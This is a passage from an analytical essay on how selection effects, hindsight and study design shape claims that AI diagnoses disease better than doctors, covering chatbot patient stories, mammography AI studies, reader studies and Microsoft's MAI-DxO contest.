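A single case can also look like several. News agencies sell the same story to many outlets. Fox News, for example, took its account of Bannon from the agency Kennedy News and Media. Tesoriere's case has a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease*, which classifies it as an incident because of its positive outcome. Someone searching for evidence will find all these pages and may mistake them for independent reports.

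In the last stage of selection, a newsroom or company chooses which stories to publish. Bannon's story had been in the press for about ten months when OpenAI published its own version, so the company could choose from cases that had already drawn attention. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* presents its usage figures alongside two patients' stories, both successes. In one, Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco told ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision in Indonesia, and ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke. Her mother went to hospital and has recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. In the other, Rich Kaplan used ChatGPT to assemble studies for an appeal against his insurer, and won. OpenAI is well placed to count how often people ask about health, but it can't tell from messages alone how often the answers were right, because most users never come back with a confirmed diagnosis.

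### Samples chosen by rule

Researchers can avoid the last two filters by collecting posts with a fixed search instead of waiting for one to go viral. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* (Kim, Parkhouse and Leung, 2026) searched two Reddit communities, one for medical questions and one about ChatGPT, for posts from November 2024 to October 2025 that contained both a health word and an AI word. Of the 1,822 posts it found, 291, by 286 authors, described someone's own use of AI for a personal or family health problem.

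The team labelled passages by what they described. They found 49 about mental health, 47 about a diagnosis that an AI had suggested, 15 about a diagnosis that remained unresolved, and 14 about a disagreement between an AI and a physician. In 24 passages, people explicitly linked their use of AI to seeking care. One post can contain several passages, so these counts can't be used to calculate a success rate.

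Many of these posts end before the diagnosis is confirmed or ruled out. One user wrote that several clinicians had failed to explain an illness, that an AI had just named a diagnosis, and that "suddenly everything makes sense". Another reported that several AI systems kept suggesting the same disease, while clinicians considered it too rare and declined to test for it. Either case could become a celebrated success or a false lead, depending on a test that might never be done. Kim and colleagues didn't judge whether the AI's suggestions were medically sound and couldn't verify what happened to anyone. They note that their search skipped deleted posts. It would therefore have missed the MTHFR post, which its author has since removed.

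Testing a chatbot on questions with known answers measures how often it is right, though under conditions unlike ordinary use. In *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis*, Zada and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 incomplete descriptions like those patients might type. The assessors unanimously judged the answer correct in only 31% of cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this figure shouldn't be applied to current models. But it was OpenAI's best model when Courtney's story appeared, and a system that does this poorly overall can still produce a story like hers. A later review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, notes that the experiment didn't measure how often anyone came to harm.

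A hospital could provide better evidence by running an AI system on every unsolved case in its files and reporting all the results. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes work in this direction by OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital, where a model reanalysed existing genetic data and helped diagnose 18 patients. One was Kyra, aged 28, who had waited nearly two decades to learn that she had a muscle disease with only about 60 published cases. Specialists made each final diagnosis and a certified laboratory confirmed it before the families heard, which is much stronger confirmation than most patient stories have. But 18 is only the number of successes, and to judge how often the model helps, a reader also needs the number of unsolved cases it analysed and the number of wrong leads specialists had to rule out.

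### Watson in Tokyo

One famous patient story about AI predates ChatGPT by years. In 2016, Japanese media reported on a woman in her sixties at a University of Tokyo hospital, whom doctors had diagnosed with acute myeloid leukaemia. When her treatment didn't go as they had hoped, they gave her genetic data to Watson, IBM's AI system, which compared it with about 20 million research papers. In about ten minutes, Watson pointed to a rarer form of leukaemia, and the doctors changed her treatment. Newspapers around the world reported that Watson had saved her life.

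IBM sold hospitals a product called Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the product. Its developers had trained it mostly on a small number of invented patients, with advice from doctors at one New York cancer centre. IBM sold much of its health business to an investment firm in 2022.

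The Tokyo diagnosis, which may well have been right, came from a system that analysed genetic data. Hospitals that bought Watson for Oncology got a different product with the same brand name. The name "ChatGPT" also covers a series of models released over time, so Courtney's success in 2023 and the mistakes ChatGPT made in that period are both poor evidence about today's model.

STAT also reported that Watson for Oncology had recommended giving a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding a drug that can itself cause serious bleeding. The patient was invented for a test, and no real person received the drug on that advice, but some retellings left this out. The internal documents were better evidence of a general problem than this one memorable case.

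### Horses and zebras

Patients who tell these stories have a serious argument that doesn't depend on any single case. Medical students learn to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, meaning that a common illness is the most likely explanation. Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients' use of AI, told NPR that a number of patients had replied, in effect, "I'm a zebra". He said his own doctors are "really good at horses" but "just don't know all the special stuff".

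Each rare disease affects few people, but the Boston researchers estimate that more than 30 million Americans, or one in ten, have one. No doctor can remember thousands of rare conditions, whereas a language model may have learned from descriptions of most of them. Appointments are also short, and each specialist tends to look at one part of the body. "Every appointment is like an island," one Reddit user wrote in a comment quoted by The Decoder.

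The rule about horses is correct for a first appointment, but it becomes less reliable as ordinary explanations fail. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about the same symptom, 990 with a common illness and 10 with a rare one. The standard treatment cures 98% of those with the common illness and none of the others. That leaves about 20 people with the common illness and all 10 with the rare one, so the rare illness now accounts for a third of the remaining patients instead of 1%. These patients are right to ask about rare diseases, and a doctor who still considers only common ones is making a mistake.

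This also makes the chatbot's job easier than the first doctor's. A system that suggested rare diseases to everyone would do badly among the original 1,000 patients and much better among the remaining 30. The chatbot's successes with long-undiagnosed patients support using it for further ideas after the usual ones have failed, but they don't show that it should see patients first.

For some people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is seeing no doctor. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. One Reddit user in Kim and colleagues' sample lived in a remote area and couldn't see a doctor. Even a mediocre chatbot might help such a person, but they would have more trouble getting its suggestions checked.

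Bannon's advice to ask doctors to test whatever the chatbot suggests, because "it can't do any harm", goes too far. A false positive can lead to more tests and sometimes to an operation. Kim and colleagues also point out that clinicians need time to assess each request, even when they decide against testing. The advice makes more sense for a cheap blood test after a year of unexplained illness than for a full-body scan after a week.

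### Stories of harm

The best-known story against medical chatbots concerns a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT about reducing his salt intake. He then consumed sodium bromide, which is toxic in quantity, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors published a case report in 2025, so the poisoning is better documented than most of the successes, but ChatGPT's part in it isn't, because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, which makes his account plausible. They still couldn't tell what he had asked, whether the reply was about food, or whether it came with a warning that he ignored.

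Selection effects apply to this case too. The man became ill enough to need hospital treatment, the cause was a kind of poisoning that doctors now rarely see, and the link to ChatGPT made it newsworthy. People who cut down on salt sensibly with a chatbot's help don't appear in medical journals. Even if only one in a million of the people who ask each week received dangerous advice, there would be 300 cases a week to choose from.

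Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR about an AI system that had advised a patient to try ivermectin, an anti-parasitic drug, for testicular cancer. He said the danger was that the patient might miss effective treatment for a treatable disease. Michigan Public doesn't report which system it was or whether the patient followed the advice. Wachter expects the benefits of AI in medicine to outweigh the dangers eventually, if they don't already.

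The filters probably hide much harm too. A patient whose cancer a chatbot finds can give interviews about it, but a patient it wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation, or may die without mentioning it to anyone. Dramatic harms such as bromide poisoning reach the press, while ordinary delays in treatment mostly don't, so the number of published stories is a poor guide to the rate of either harm or success.

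## Studies that re-read old scans

Patients' stories seldom include a count of the times the chatbot was wrong. For scans, researchers can count an AI system's errors because hospital archives hold old images along with records of who later developed cancer. They can run a new system on these images and compare its alerts with what happened to the patients. Claims that AI "saw the tumour years earlier" usually come from such retrospective studies, and how much these studies prove depends on which scans the researchers chose.

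### Cancers that radiologists had missed

Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues collected the 3D mammograms of 224 women who developed interval cancers after radiologists had cleared them at screening. They ran a commercial system, Lunit INSIGHT DBT, on the old images, and it marked the exact site of the cancer in 73 of the women (32.6%). *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, a 2025 article from the Radiological Society of North America, shows one of the 73, a 41-year-old woman who developed a lump ten months after a clear mammogram. The AI marked the place on her original images where the cancer appeared.

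The radiologists were bound to score 0 out of 224 on these scans. If a radiologist had caught one of the cancers at screening, it would not have been an interval cancer, and Bahl's team would have left it out. The AI therefore could not score lower than the radiologists. Bahl's team gave the AI credit only when it marked the right spot, which reduced the role of luck but left the radiologists' score fixed at zero.

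Other studies of this type report similar fractions. Patient Care Online's *AI Detects Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers Previously Undetected by Radiologists* describes a test of a rival product, made by Hologic, at the same hospital. The product found 32% of the cancers that radiologists had missed. In *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software*, the figure was 31.3%. "Occult" means that a mammogram shows no sign of the cancer, but people made that judgement, so this set also consists of cancers that people had missed.

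In the invented screening programme, the doctor missed 15 cancers, and the AI flagged 10 of them. A researcher who collected only those 15 would report that AI finds 67% of the cancers doctors miss. The AI missed 9 cancers, and the doctor flagged 4 of them, so a researcher who instead collected the AI's misses could report that doctors find 44% of the cancers AI misses.

Bahl's team also tested the AI on 1,000 other patients, but the headline didn't include those results. The AI located 84.4% of 334 cancers that radiologists had found and missed about 52. It flagged 14.1% of 333 healthy women whom radiologists had cleared and 26.8% of another 333 whom they had recalled. The radiologists' score is fixed in advance in these groups too, at either 100% or zero. A fair comparison has to weight each group by how common it is. The table does this for 10,000 women, using assumed group sizes that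 are roughly right for American screening.

| Group | Women | Flagged by radiologists | Flagged by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, caught by radiologists | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Cancer, missed by radiologists | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Healthy, recalled by radiologists | 900 | 900 | 241 |
| Healthy, cleared by radiologists | 9,040 | 0 | 1,275 |

On these assumptions, the AI that "catches one-third" of missed cancers would by itself find about 45 cancers and raise about 1,500 false alarms, compared with 50 cancers and 900 false alarms for the radiologists. A different threshold would change both of the AI's numbers.

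Bahl recommends the AI as a second reader, whose job is to catch what the first reader missed, so its success on missed cancers is the right thing to measure. But the hospital also needs to know how many false alerts the AI would add. Here it would catch three more cancers and raise 1,275 alerts on healthy women whom the radiologists had cleared, or about 400 alerts per cancer. Radiologists would presumably dismiss most of these alerts quickly, but they might also dismiss some of the three cancers.

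Hologic's system missed about 10 of every 100 cancers that radiologists had caught and found 32 of every 100 they had missed. On its own, it would find more cancers than radiologists only if they miss more than about 31 for every 100 they catch. Whether they miss that many depends on what counts as a miss.

### Hindsight and missing follow-up

A radiologist who knows where a tumour later appeared often sees something at that spot on an earlier scan. According to *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, about a third of newly diagnosed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier mammograms. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* puts the share at up to half, but this includes minor findings that looked benign as well as obvious cancers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans,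 Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) cites figures from 10% to 35% for the share of cancers that reviewers judge "missed", and attributes some of the variation to whether the reviewers knew about the later cancer.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) classes nearly half of all missed breast cancers as true perceptual errors because the cancers were visible in retrospect. This seems too harsh, because many healthy women have faint marks like those that turn out to be cancer, and a radiologist who acted on all of them would recall many women unnecessarily. A fairer test would mix the old scans with scans of healthy women and give them to radiologists who don't know the outcomes. Researchers could then compare the share of cancers the radiologists flagged with the share the AI flagged.

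Some interval cancers show no suspicious sign on the earlier screening mammogram. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, re-examined the mammograms of 158 interval cancers from the Dutch city. They judged that 26% had been missed because of radiologist error or technical faults. Another 58% had shown no suspicious sign at the earlier screening, and 16% didn't show on a mammogram even at diagnosis. An AI that flags a quarter or a third of interval cancers may therefore be finding many of the detectable ones, although the mammograms in this study were taken with older equipment.

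Reviewers of old scans also can't always tell whether an AI's alert was right. When a radiologist recalled a woman, further tests showed whether the recall was justified. When an AI flags the old scan of a woman whom radiologists cleared, it's too late to test her as she was then, so researchers have to wait for a diagnosis to turn up in her records. They credit the AI if one does and count a false alarm if none does, even though she may have a slow-growing tumour that nobody has found yet. They can also credit the AI wrongly, because a cancer diagnosed three years later may be new, and the alert may have been about something harmless elsewhere in the breast.

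### Google's study of NHS mammograms

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and several British hospitals and universities, tested Google's own system on mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). They sampled 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each of five screening services, rather than choosing cases by who had missed them. The women were screened mostly in 2015 and 2016, and 115,973 remained after exclusions. The team used records covering the 39 months after each mammogram, long enough to include the next screening, which in Britain comes after three years.

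Two people read each mammogram in the NHS programme, and the main comparison was between the AI and the first reader. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the reader. The AI flagged about 1,082 cancers and the reader about 874. The AI raised about 6,500 false alarms and the reader about 5,500, or roughly five more for each extra cancer the AI found.

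Both sensitivities look low because the long follow-up includes many cancers that nobody found at the time. The table breaks down the AI's results, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Women | Flagged by AI | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer found at that screening | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| Interval cancer | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 789 | 198 | 25.1% |
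| All cancers | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |
| No cancer found | 113,972 | 6,500 | 5.7% |

A study confined to interval cancers would have produced only the second row, and a press office could have announced that AI catches a quarter of the cancers missed at screening. That announcement would leave out the other rows, which show that the AI failed to flag about 76 cancers the NHS had found and flagged about 6,500 women in whom no cancer appeared. A study with no follow-up would have counted only the cancers found at that screening and reported a sensitivity of 91% for the same system.

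The table also shows how much the result depends on cancers found three years later. Of the cancers found at that screening or before the next one, the AI flagged about 884 and the NHS programme, with its two readers, found 876. Most of the AI's lead over the programme comes from the 198 cancers diagnosed at the next screening. An earlier diagnosis might have greatly helped some of these women, but others may have had tumours that were too small to detect at the time or grew so slowly that three years made no difference.

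Some of the AI's hits also marked the wrong place. When it flagged a woman with a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88.0% of the time and the precise lesion 58.1% of the time. If the researchers had credited only precise marks, the AI would have found about 15% of interval cancers instead of 25%. The AI also flagged 5.7% of women without cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 64 of the 1,125 women with interval or next-screening cancers even if their scans had shown no sign of disease.

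The AI was more sensitive than both the second reader and the programme's final decision. Additional readers make that decision when the first two disagree or, in some services, whenever either wants to recall a woman. For invasive cancers, the AI's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 43% for the first reader and 46% for both the second reader and the final decision. Its specificity was "noninferior" to all three, meaning that the researchers could rule out a shortfall of more than five percentage points.

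Kelly and colleagues call that margin of five percentage points stringent by the field's past standards, but it is very loose for false alarms. In this study, 5% of the healthy women is about 5,700 people, more than the total number of false alarms the first reader raised. The programme's final decisions recalled 4.0% of women, and the AI alone would have recalled 6.5%. The published rates work out at about 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with five in the comparison with the first reader. Kelly and colleagues warn that small differences in specificity can mean large differences in the number of healthy women sent for tests.

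The AI did best with women attending screening for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader and 8.5% for the final decision. It also flagged slightly more cancers than the first reader, though that difference could be due to chance. With women who had attended before, the AI recalled more than the human readers did, probably because people can compare a new mammogram with earlier ones and the AI analyzed only the new one.

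Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. This picked up 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. Total reading time fell by 32%, although the number of readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60%. But the simulation shows only which cancers would have reached the people who settle disagreements, and they could have overruled the AI on some of the 231.

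The study's second phase tested the system on new patients. From November 2023 to February 2024, it read 9,266 mammograms from 12 London sites as they came in, but no one used its results. The threshold the team had set using the old scans turned out to be far too low. At one service, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first reader. At the other, it flagged 12.3%, compared with 5.3% for the first reader.

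After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, aiming to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. The gap fell to 2.0 points at one service but was still 5.3 at the other. Judging by its ROC curve, the AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well as before, but its scores had shifted. The scans used to set the threshold were about eight years older than the new ones, and in that time services had bought newer machines and human readers had become more specific. There was already a hint of this in the archived scans, where the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% on the older model. A hospital relying only on the retrospective results would have expected about half as many alerts as it got.

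This phase included only 73 cancers and three months of follow-up, so it can't confirm the AI's advantage in sensitivity. In the retrospective phase, the team replaced most women who had no later screening, to be sure who was healthy. Kelly and colleagues note that this may have removed women who struggle to attend.

### When the headline is about AI's misses

Critics can use the same design. EMJ's *AI Misses Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers, Study Finds* reports on a 2025 paper by J. Y. Kim and co-authors, *Added value of diffusion-weighted imaging*. The researchers ran an AI system on the images of 414 women recently diagnosed with breast cancer. A cancer counted as found only if the AI gave it a suspicious score and marked it in the right place. By that standard, the AI missed 127 of the cancers (30.7%). It was nearly five times as likely to miss tumours of 2 centimetres or less as larger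 ones, and it was also more likely to miss cancers in dense breast tissue.

Two radiologists then looked for the missed cancers on diffusion-weighted MRI, which shows how water moves through tissue, and found 83.5% and 79.5% of them. The result suggests that this kind of MRI can reveal cancers that AI misses on a mammogram. It can't show that radiologists would have done better than the AI with the same mammograms, because no radiologist read them without knowing the outcome. All 414 women had cancer, so the study can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate for either the AI or the radiologists. EMJ mentions near the end that the study included only women with cancer.

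An AI's miss rate means little without the experts' miss rate for comparison. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* scored the AI and the radiologists on the same mammograms. The AI missed 40.3% of the 454 cancers, and the radiologists missed 46.5%. Both rates are high because doctors had found many of these cancers by ultrasound or other means. This study, too, included only women with cancer, so it can't show whether the AI or the radiologists raised more false alarms.

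The results also depend on the mix of cancers in a study. In a Korean study that Diagnostic Imaging covered in 2025, AI missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers, or 14%, less than half the rate in Kim's study. Reviewers judged 61.7% of the 154 to be "actionable", meaning that a reader could reasonably have acted on what the mammogram showed. The reviewers knew that every woman had cancer, so hindsight can exaggerate the AI's mistakes just as it exaggerates the radiologists'.

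Studies of whole screening populations give a better picture of the AI's errors, if readers check the denominator. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues reviewed seven retrospective studies covering 447,676 mammography examinations in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* (2024). Five tested versions of one product, Transpara, which scores each examination up to 10. With the threshold at 3, missed cancers made up 0.02% of all examinations and false alarms made up 72%. With the threshold at 9, the figures were 0.12% and 11%.

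The miss rate of 0.12% is low partly because it is a share of all examinations, and fewer than 1% of those involved cancer. In one Norwegian study in the review, the AI missed 212 of the 957 cancers in 122,969 examinations, which is 22% of the cancers but 0.17% of the examinations.

The review also shows how much follow-up can change a study's results. In a Spanish study, the AI missed 13 cancers at the chosen threshold. All 13 were interval cancers, so without follow-up the researchers would have reported that it missed none. Two of the other studies counted only cancers found at screening. Zeng and colleagues found only one study that reported alerts in the wrong place and only one that reported whether the software had failed to process any images.

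### Doctors in the laboratory

In a reader study, doctors and an AI read the same past cases, so neither side's score is fixed in advance. Contests on written cases work the same way. For scans, researchers often use enriched case sets, which contain a higher share of disease than routine practice. Molins, Macià and colleagues gave 28 readers 200 mammograms with 30 cancers in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008). A test set for Australian radiologists described in *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* had 20 cancers in 60 cases.

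Evans and colleagues tested how this enrichment affects human readers. They took 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't, gave them invented names and slipped them into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The additions raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' work only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. They missed an average of 12% of the same cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

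False alarms, by contrast, rose from 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the session, though this difference could be chance. The pattern suggests that people lower their threshold for reporting disease when they expect to find it. The two settings differed in other ways, so the experiment can't prove that rarity was the cause, but laboratory studies of visual search have found the same effect with simpler tasks. Evans and colleagues point out that reluctance to report rare events is usually sensible. In cancer screening, though, it leads to deaths. This is one of the better arguments for using AI there, because a program with a fixed threshold is just as likely to flag a given scan after processing hundreds of healthy ones.

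Other laboratory readers have recalled far more people than they would in practice. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of 200 cases when there was no limit on recalls. The paper suggests that they expected the set to contain more cancers than ordinary screening and knew that no real patient would be affected. They also lacked the patients' histories and earlier images, and without these a doctor may recall someone as a precaution.

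David Gur and colleagues compared radiologists' performance in the clinic and the laboratory in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. On average they performed significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, but both results can be true because Gur's team looked at sensitivity and specificity together. Readers who recall more people in the laboratory can catch more cancers and still do worse overall if their false alarms rise enough.

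Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, are more optimistic about test sets. They found reasonable agreement between radiologists' results on a test set and in actual practice, as long as the readers had earlier images and results were compared for groups rather than individuals.

Laboratory conditions can bias a comparison between doctors and AI in either direction. An AI with a fixed threshold treats a scan the same way however many cancers are in the set, but doctors may not. They may catch more cancers than usual, which makes the AI's sensitivity look less impressive, and raise more false alarms, which makes its specificity look better. Taking away earlier images and patient histories hurts only the doctors if the AI never used them.

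### Which experts, and how many

Whether AI beats doctors can also depend on which doctors took part. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024), Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues found 53 studies that compared AI with people at diagnosing skin conditions from images, and pooled 19 of them. The AI's figures differ between the rows below because each row draws on different studies.

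| Comparison group | AI sensitivity | Clinicians' sensitivity | AI specificity | Clinicians' specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalists | 92.5% | 64.6% | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| Expert dermatologists | 86.3% | 84.2% | 78.4% | 74.4% |

The AI caught far more cancers than generalists did but raised more false alarms. Salinas and colleagues call the AI and experts clinically comparable. The individual studies vary even more. One compared an AI with 27 final-year medical students who had just had an hour of training, and found that they performed similarly. In another, which used real patients instead of archived images, a single expert dermatologist had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 72%, compared with 68% and 54% for the AI.

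The comparison also depends on what the doctors know about the patient. In a Korean study in the same review, 60 doctors judged images of pigmented marks, some of which were melanomas. When the doctors were also given clinical information about the patients, their specificity rose from 69.5% to 76.4% and their sensitivity rose slightly. The AI was still ahead, but its lead would have looked bigger in a study that used only the images.

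Specialists also differ widely from one another. OBG Management (2008) summarises a study of 123 American radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms of women with possible symptoms of breast cancer. Their sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. Some of that spread must be luck, since each radiologist read only about 290 mammograms on average, few of which would have shown cancer. Even so, a study that recruits three or four readers could easily get an unusually good or bad group, and its result would be a poor guide to radiologists in general.

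The research that produced the early headlines normally compared AI with small groups of experts. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images. The median number of experts per study was four. Only nine studies were prospective, and only six tested the AI in a real clinical setting. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 at high risk of bias.

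The studies' abstracts claimed more than these designs justified. Of the 77 abstracts that compared the AI with clinicians, 23 called it superior, 13 comparable or better, and 25 comparable. Another 14 said it could help clinicians, and only 2 said it was not superior. Nine abstracts warned that the AI still needed prospective trials, but none of those nine called it superior. Seven papers said doctors could already use the system, although researchers had tested only two of the seven prospectively in real clinics.

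Nagendran and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing cataracts in children that was 98% accurate in a non-randomised study. In a later trial with 350 patients, its accuracy fell to 87%, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

Research from those years could also be unfair to the AI. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that 355 of them took the correct answer from a radiologist's report. An AI tested this way is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the report, even if the AI is right. Only 46 studies used pathology reports, which are a stronger reference standard. The review also found that performance fell by an average of 6% when researchers tested a system on data from elsewhere, and by 44% in the worst case.

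Eric Topol, who co-wrote the BMJ review, objected to the contests themselves. He told *Fortune* that there was a "nutty inclination to pit machines versus doctors" (Vanian, *Is A.I. better at diagnosing illnesses than doctors?*). His reason was that a doctor would always check any serious finding. That was a reasonable view in 2020, but a screening service that is considering software in place of one of its two readers, as Kelly and colleagues propose for the NHS, needs to know how the software compares with that reader.

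Recent reviews suggest that the research has improved, though none repeats the BMJ review's counts on the same kind of studies. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (2025) covered 56 studies of AI in cancer care, 40 of which compared AI with clinicians. The average was 12 clinicians per model, with a range from 1 to 109. The typical comparison may not have grown as much as the change from the BMJ review's median of 4 to this average of 12 implies, because a few very large studies can raise an average well above the median, and this review included only systems that had passed a test on outside data.

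*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* (2025) reports a growing number of prospective studies in breast imaging. The German PRAIM study and the Swedish MASAI trial have since followed hundreds of thousands of women in total. Progress has been slower in some other fields. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* (2025) examined 27 studies of AI that looks for a dangerous swelling at the back of the eye. Most did not meet the reporting standards for AI in medical imaging. Their results sections were the weakest part and often left out basic information about who the patients were.

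## AI against doctors on written cases

Researchers have tested diagnostic software on written cases since the 1950s. A doctor or a program reads about a patient and suggests a diagnosis, and a judge compares that diagnosis with the known answer. As in a reader study, neither side's score is fixed in advance, but the result still depends on which patients somebody chose to write about.

### How a patient becomes a teaching case

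The best-known cases are the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors reason through a real patient's illness before learning the diagnosis. Journals choose cases that teach readers something, so they favour rare diseases and common ones that look unusual. They also need a confirmed diagnosis, which excludes patients whose illness nobody ever explained. The writer of a case already knows the diagnosis when deciding which details from the patient's records to keep. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which proposes a test built from real emergency visits for chest pain, makes this criticism of several AI benchmarks.

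Doctors rarely write up patients who turned out to be fine, so a system that always suspects something rare can still score well on published cases. Suppose a program assumes that every long-lasting cough has a rare cause, a doctor assumes that every one has a common cause, and each always identifies the right cause when that assumption is correct. If 15 of 20 published coughs had a rare cause, the program scores 75% and the doctor 25%. In a general practice where one such cough in 200 has a rare cause, the program is right 0.5% of the time and the doctor 99.5%. Real doctors and AI systems are more flexible, but the example shows that the choice of cases alone can reverse the result.

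Editors also tend to choose cases that doctors find difficult, which lowers the doctors' scores. These cases may not be as difficult for a language model, because a disease that a doctor sees once in a career may appear in thousands of the documents the model learned from. The journal could print the answers because other doctors eventually solved the cases, but those doctors often had specialist colleagues and much more time than a contest allows.

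### The two versions of Microsoft's contest

In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* introduced the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks for mistakes.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describes a game built from 304 consecutive *New England Journal* cases. The player sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test the real patient never had, this model invents a plausible result.

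A third model, OpenAI's o3, grades the diagnosis. MAI-DxO also ran on o3 in the main results, which might have biased the grades in its favour. But when doctors at Microsoft graded 112 of the answers, they disagreed with only five of o3's grades, and they thought four of those five were too strict.

The game is harder to exploit than many written-case benchmarks because a player can't win by listing ten diseases, and every medical test ordered adds to a bill. But it includes no healthy patients, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives.

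At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and the group's median experience was 12 years. Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as they could, without search engines or other online sources because the answers were online. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI attempted all 304. This difference didn't help the AI, which tended to do better on the recent cases.

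Most of the AI's lead came from the underlying language model, o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel. The panel added at most seven points. It did more to reduce costs, and in one setting it slightly beat o3's accuracy for less than a third of the testing cost.

Nori and colleagues illustrate the panel's advantage with a showcase example. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser early and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But on average, at the standard setting, the panel raised o3's accuracy by only about three points, which was not statistically significant.

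Microsoft's second version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Some doctors could now use textbooks and internet searches, and the team added a set of patients admitted to hospital through American emergency departments. The 2026 figures below come from 박 (2026), a Korean news report titled *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Cases and comparator | AI | Doctors | Gap in points | AI's score divided by doctors' |
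| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New England Journal* cases, no references (2025) | 85.5% | 19.9% | 66 | 4.3 |
| *New England Journal* cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| *New England Journal* cases, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| Emergency admissions (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

The AI's score hardly changes from row to row, so the gap narrows almost entirely because the doctors score higher. Giving them references narrowed it by 14 points, and the emergency cases narrowed it by another 14, if the doctors worked under similar conditions in both tests. Together with the small differences between the two versions, these changes halved the original gap.

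The ratio of the AI's accuracy to the doctors' falls faster than the gap between them, partly because the doctors' score limits how high the ratio can go. An AI can be at most five times as accurate as doctors who score 20%, and at most twice as accurate as doctors who score 50%. "Four times as accurate as doctors" therefore reflects how hard the cases were as well as how good the AI was. In terms of errors, the AI misdiagnosed 20% of the emergency patients and the doctors 53%.

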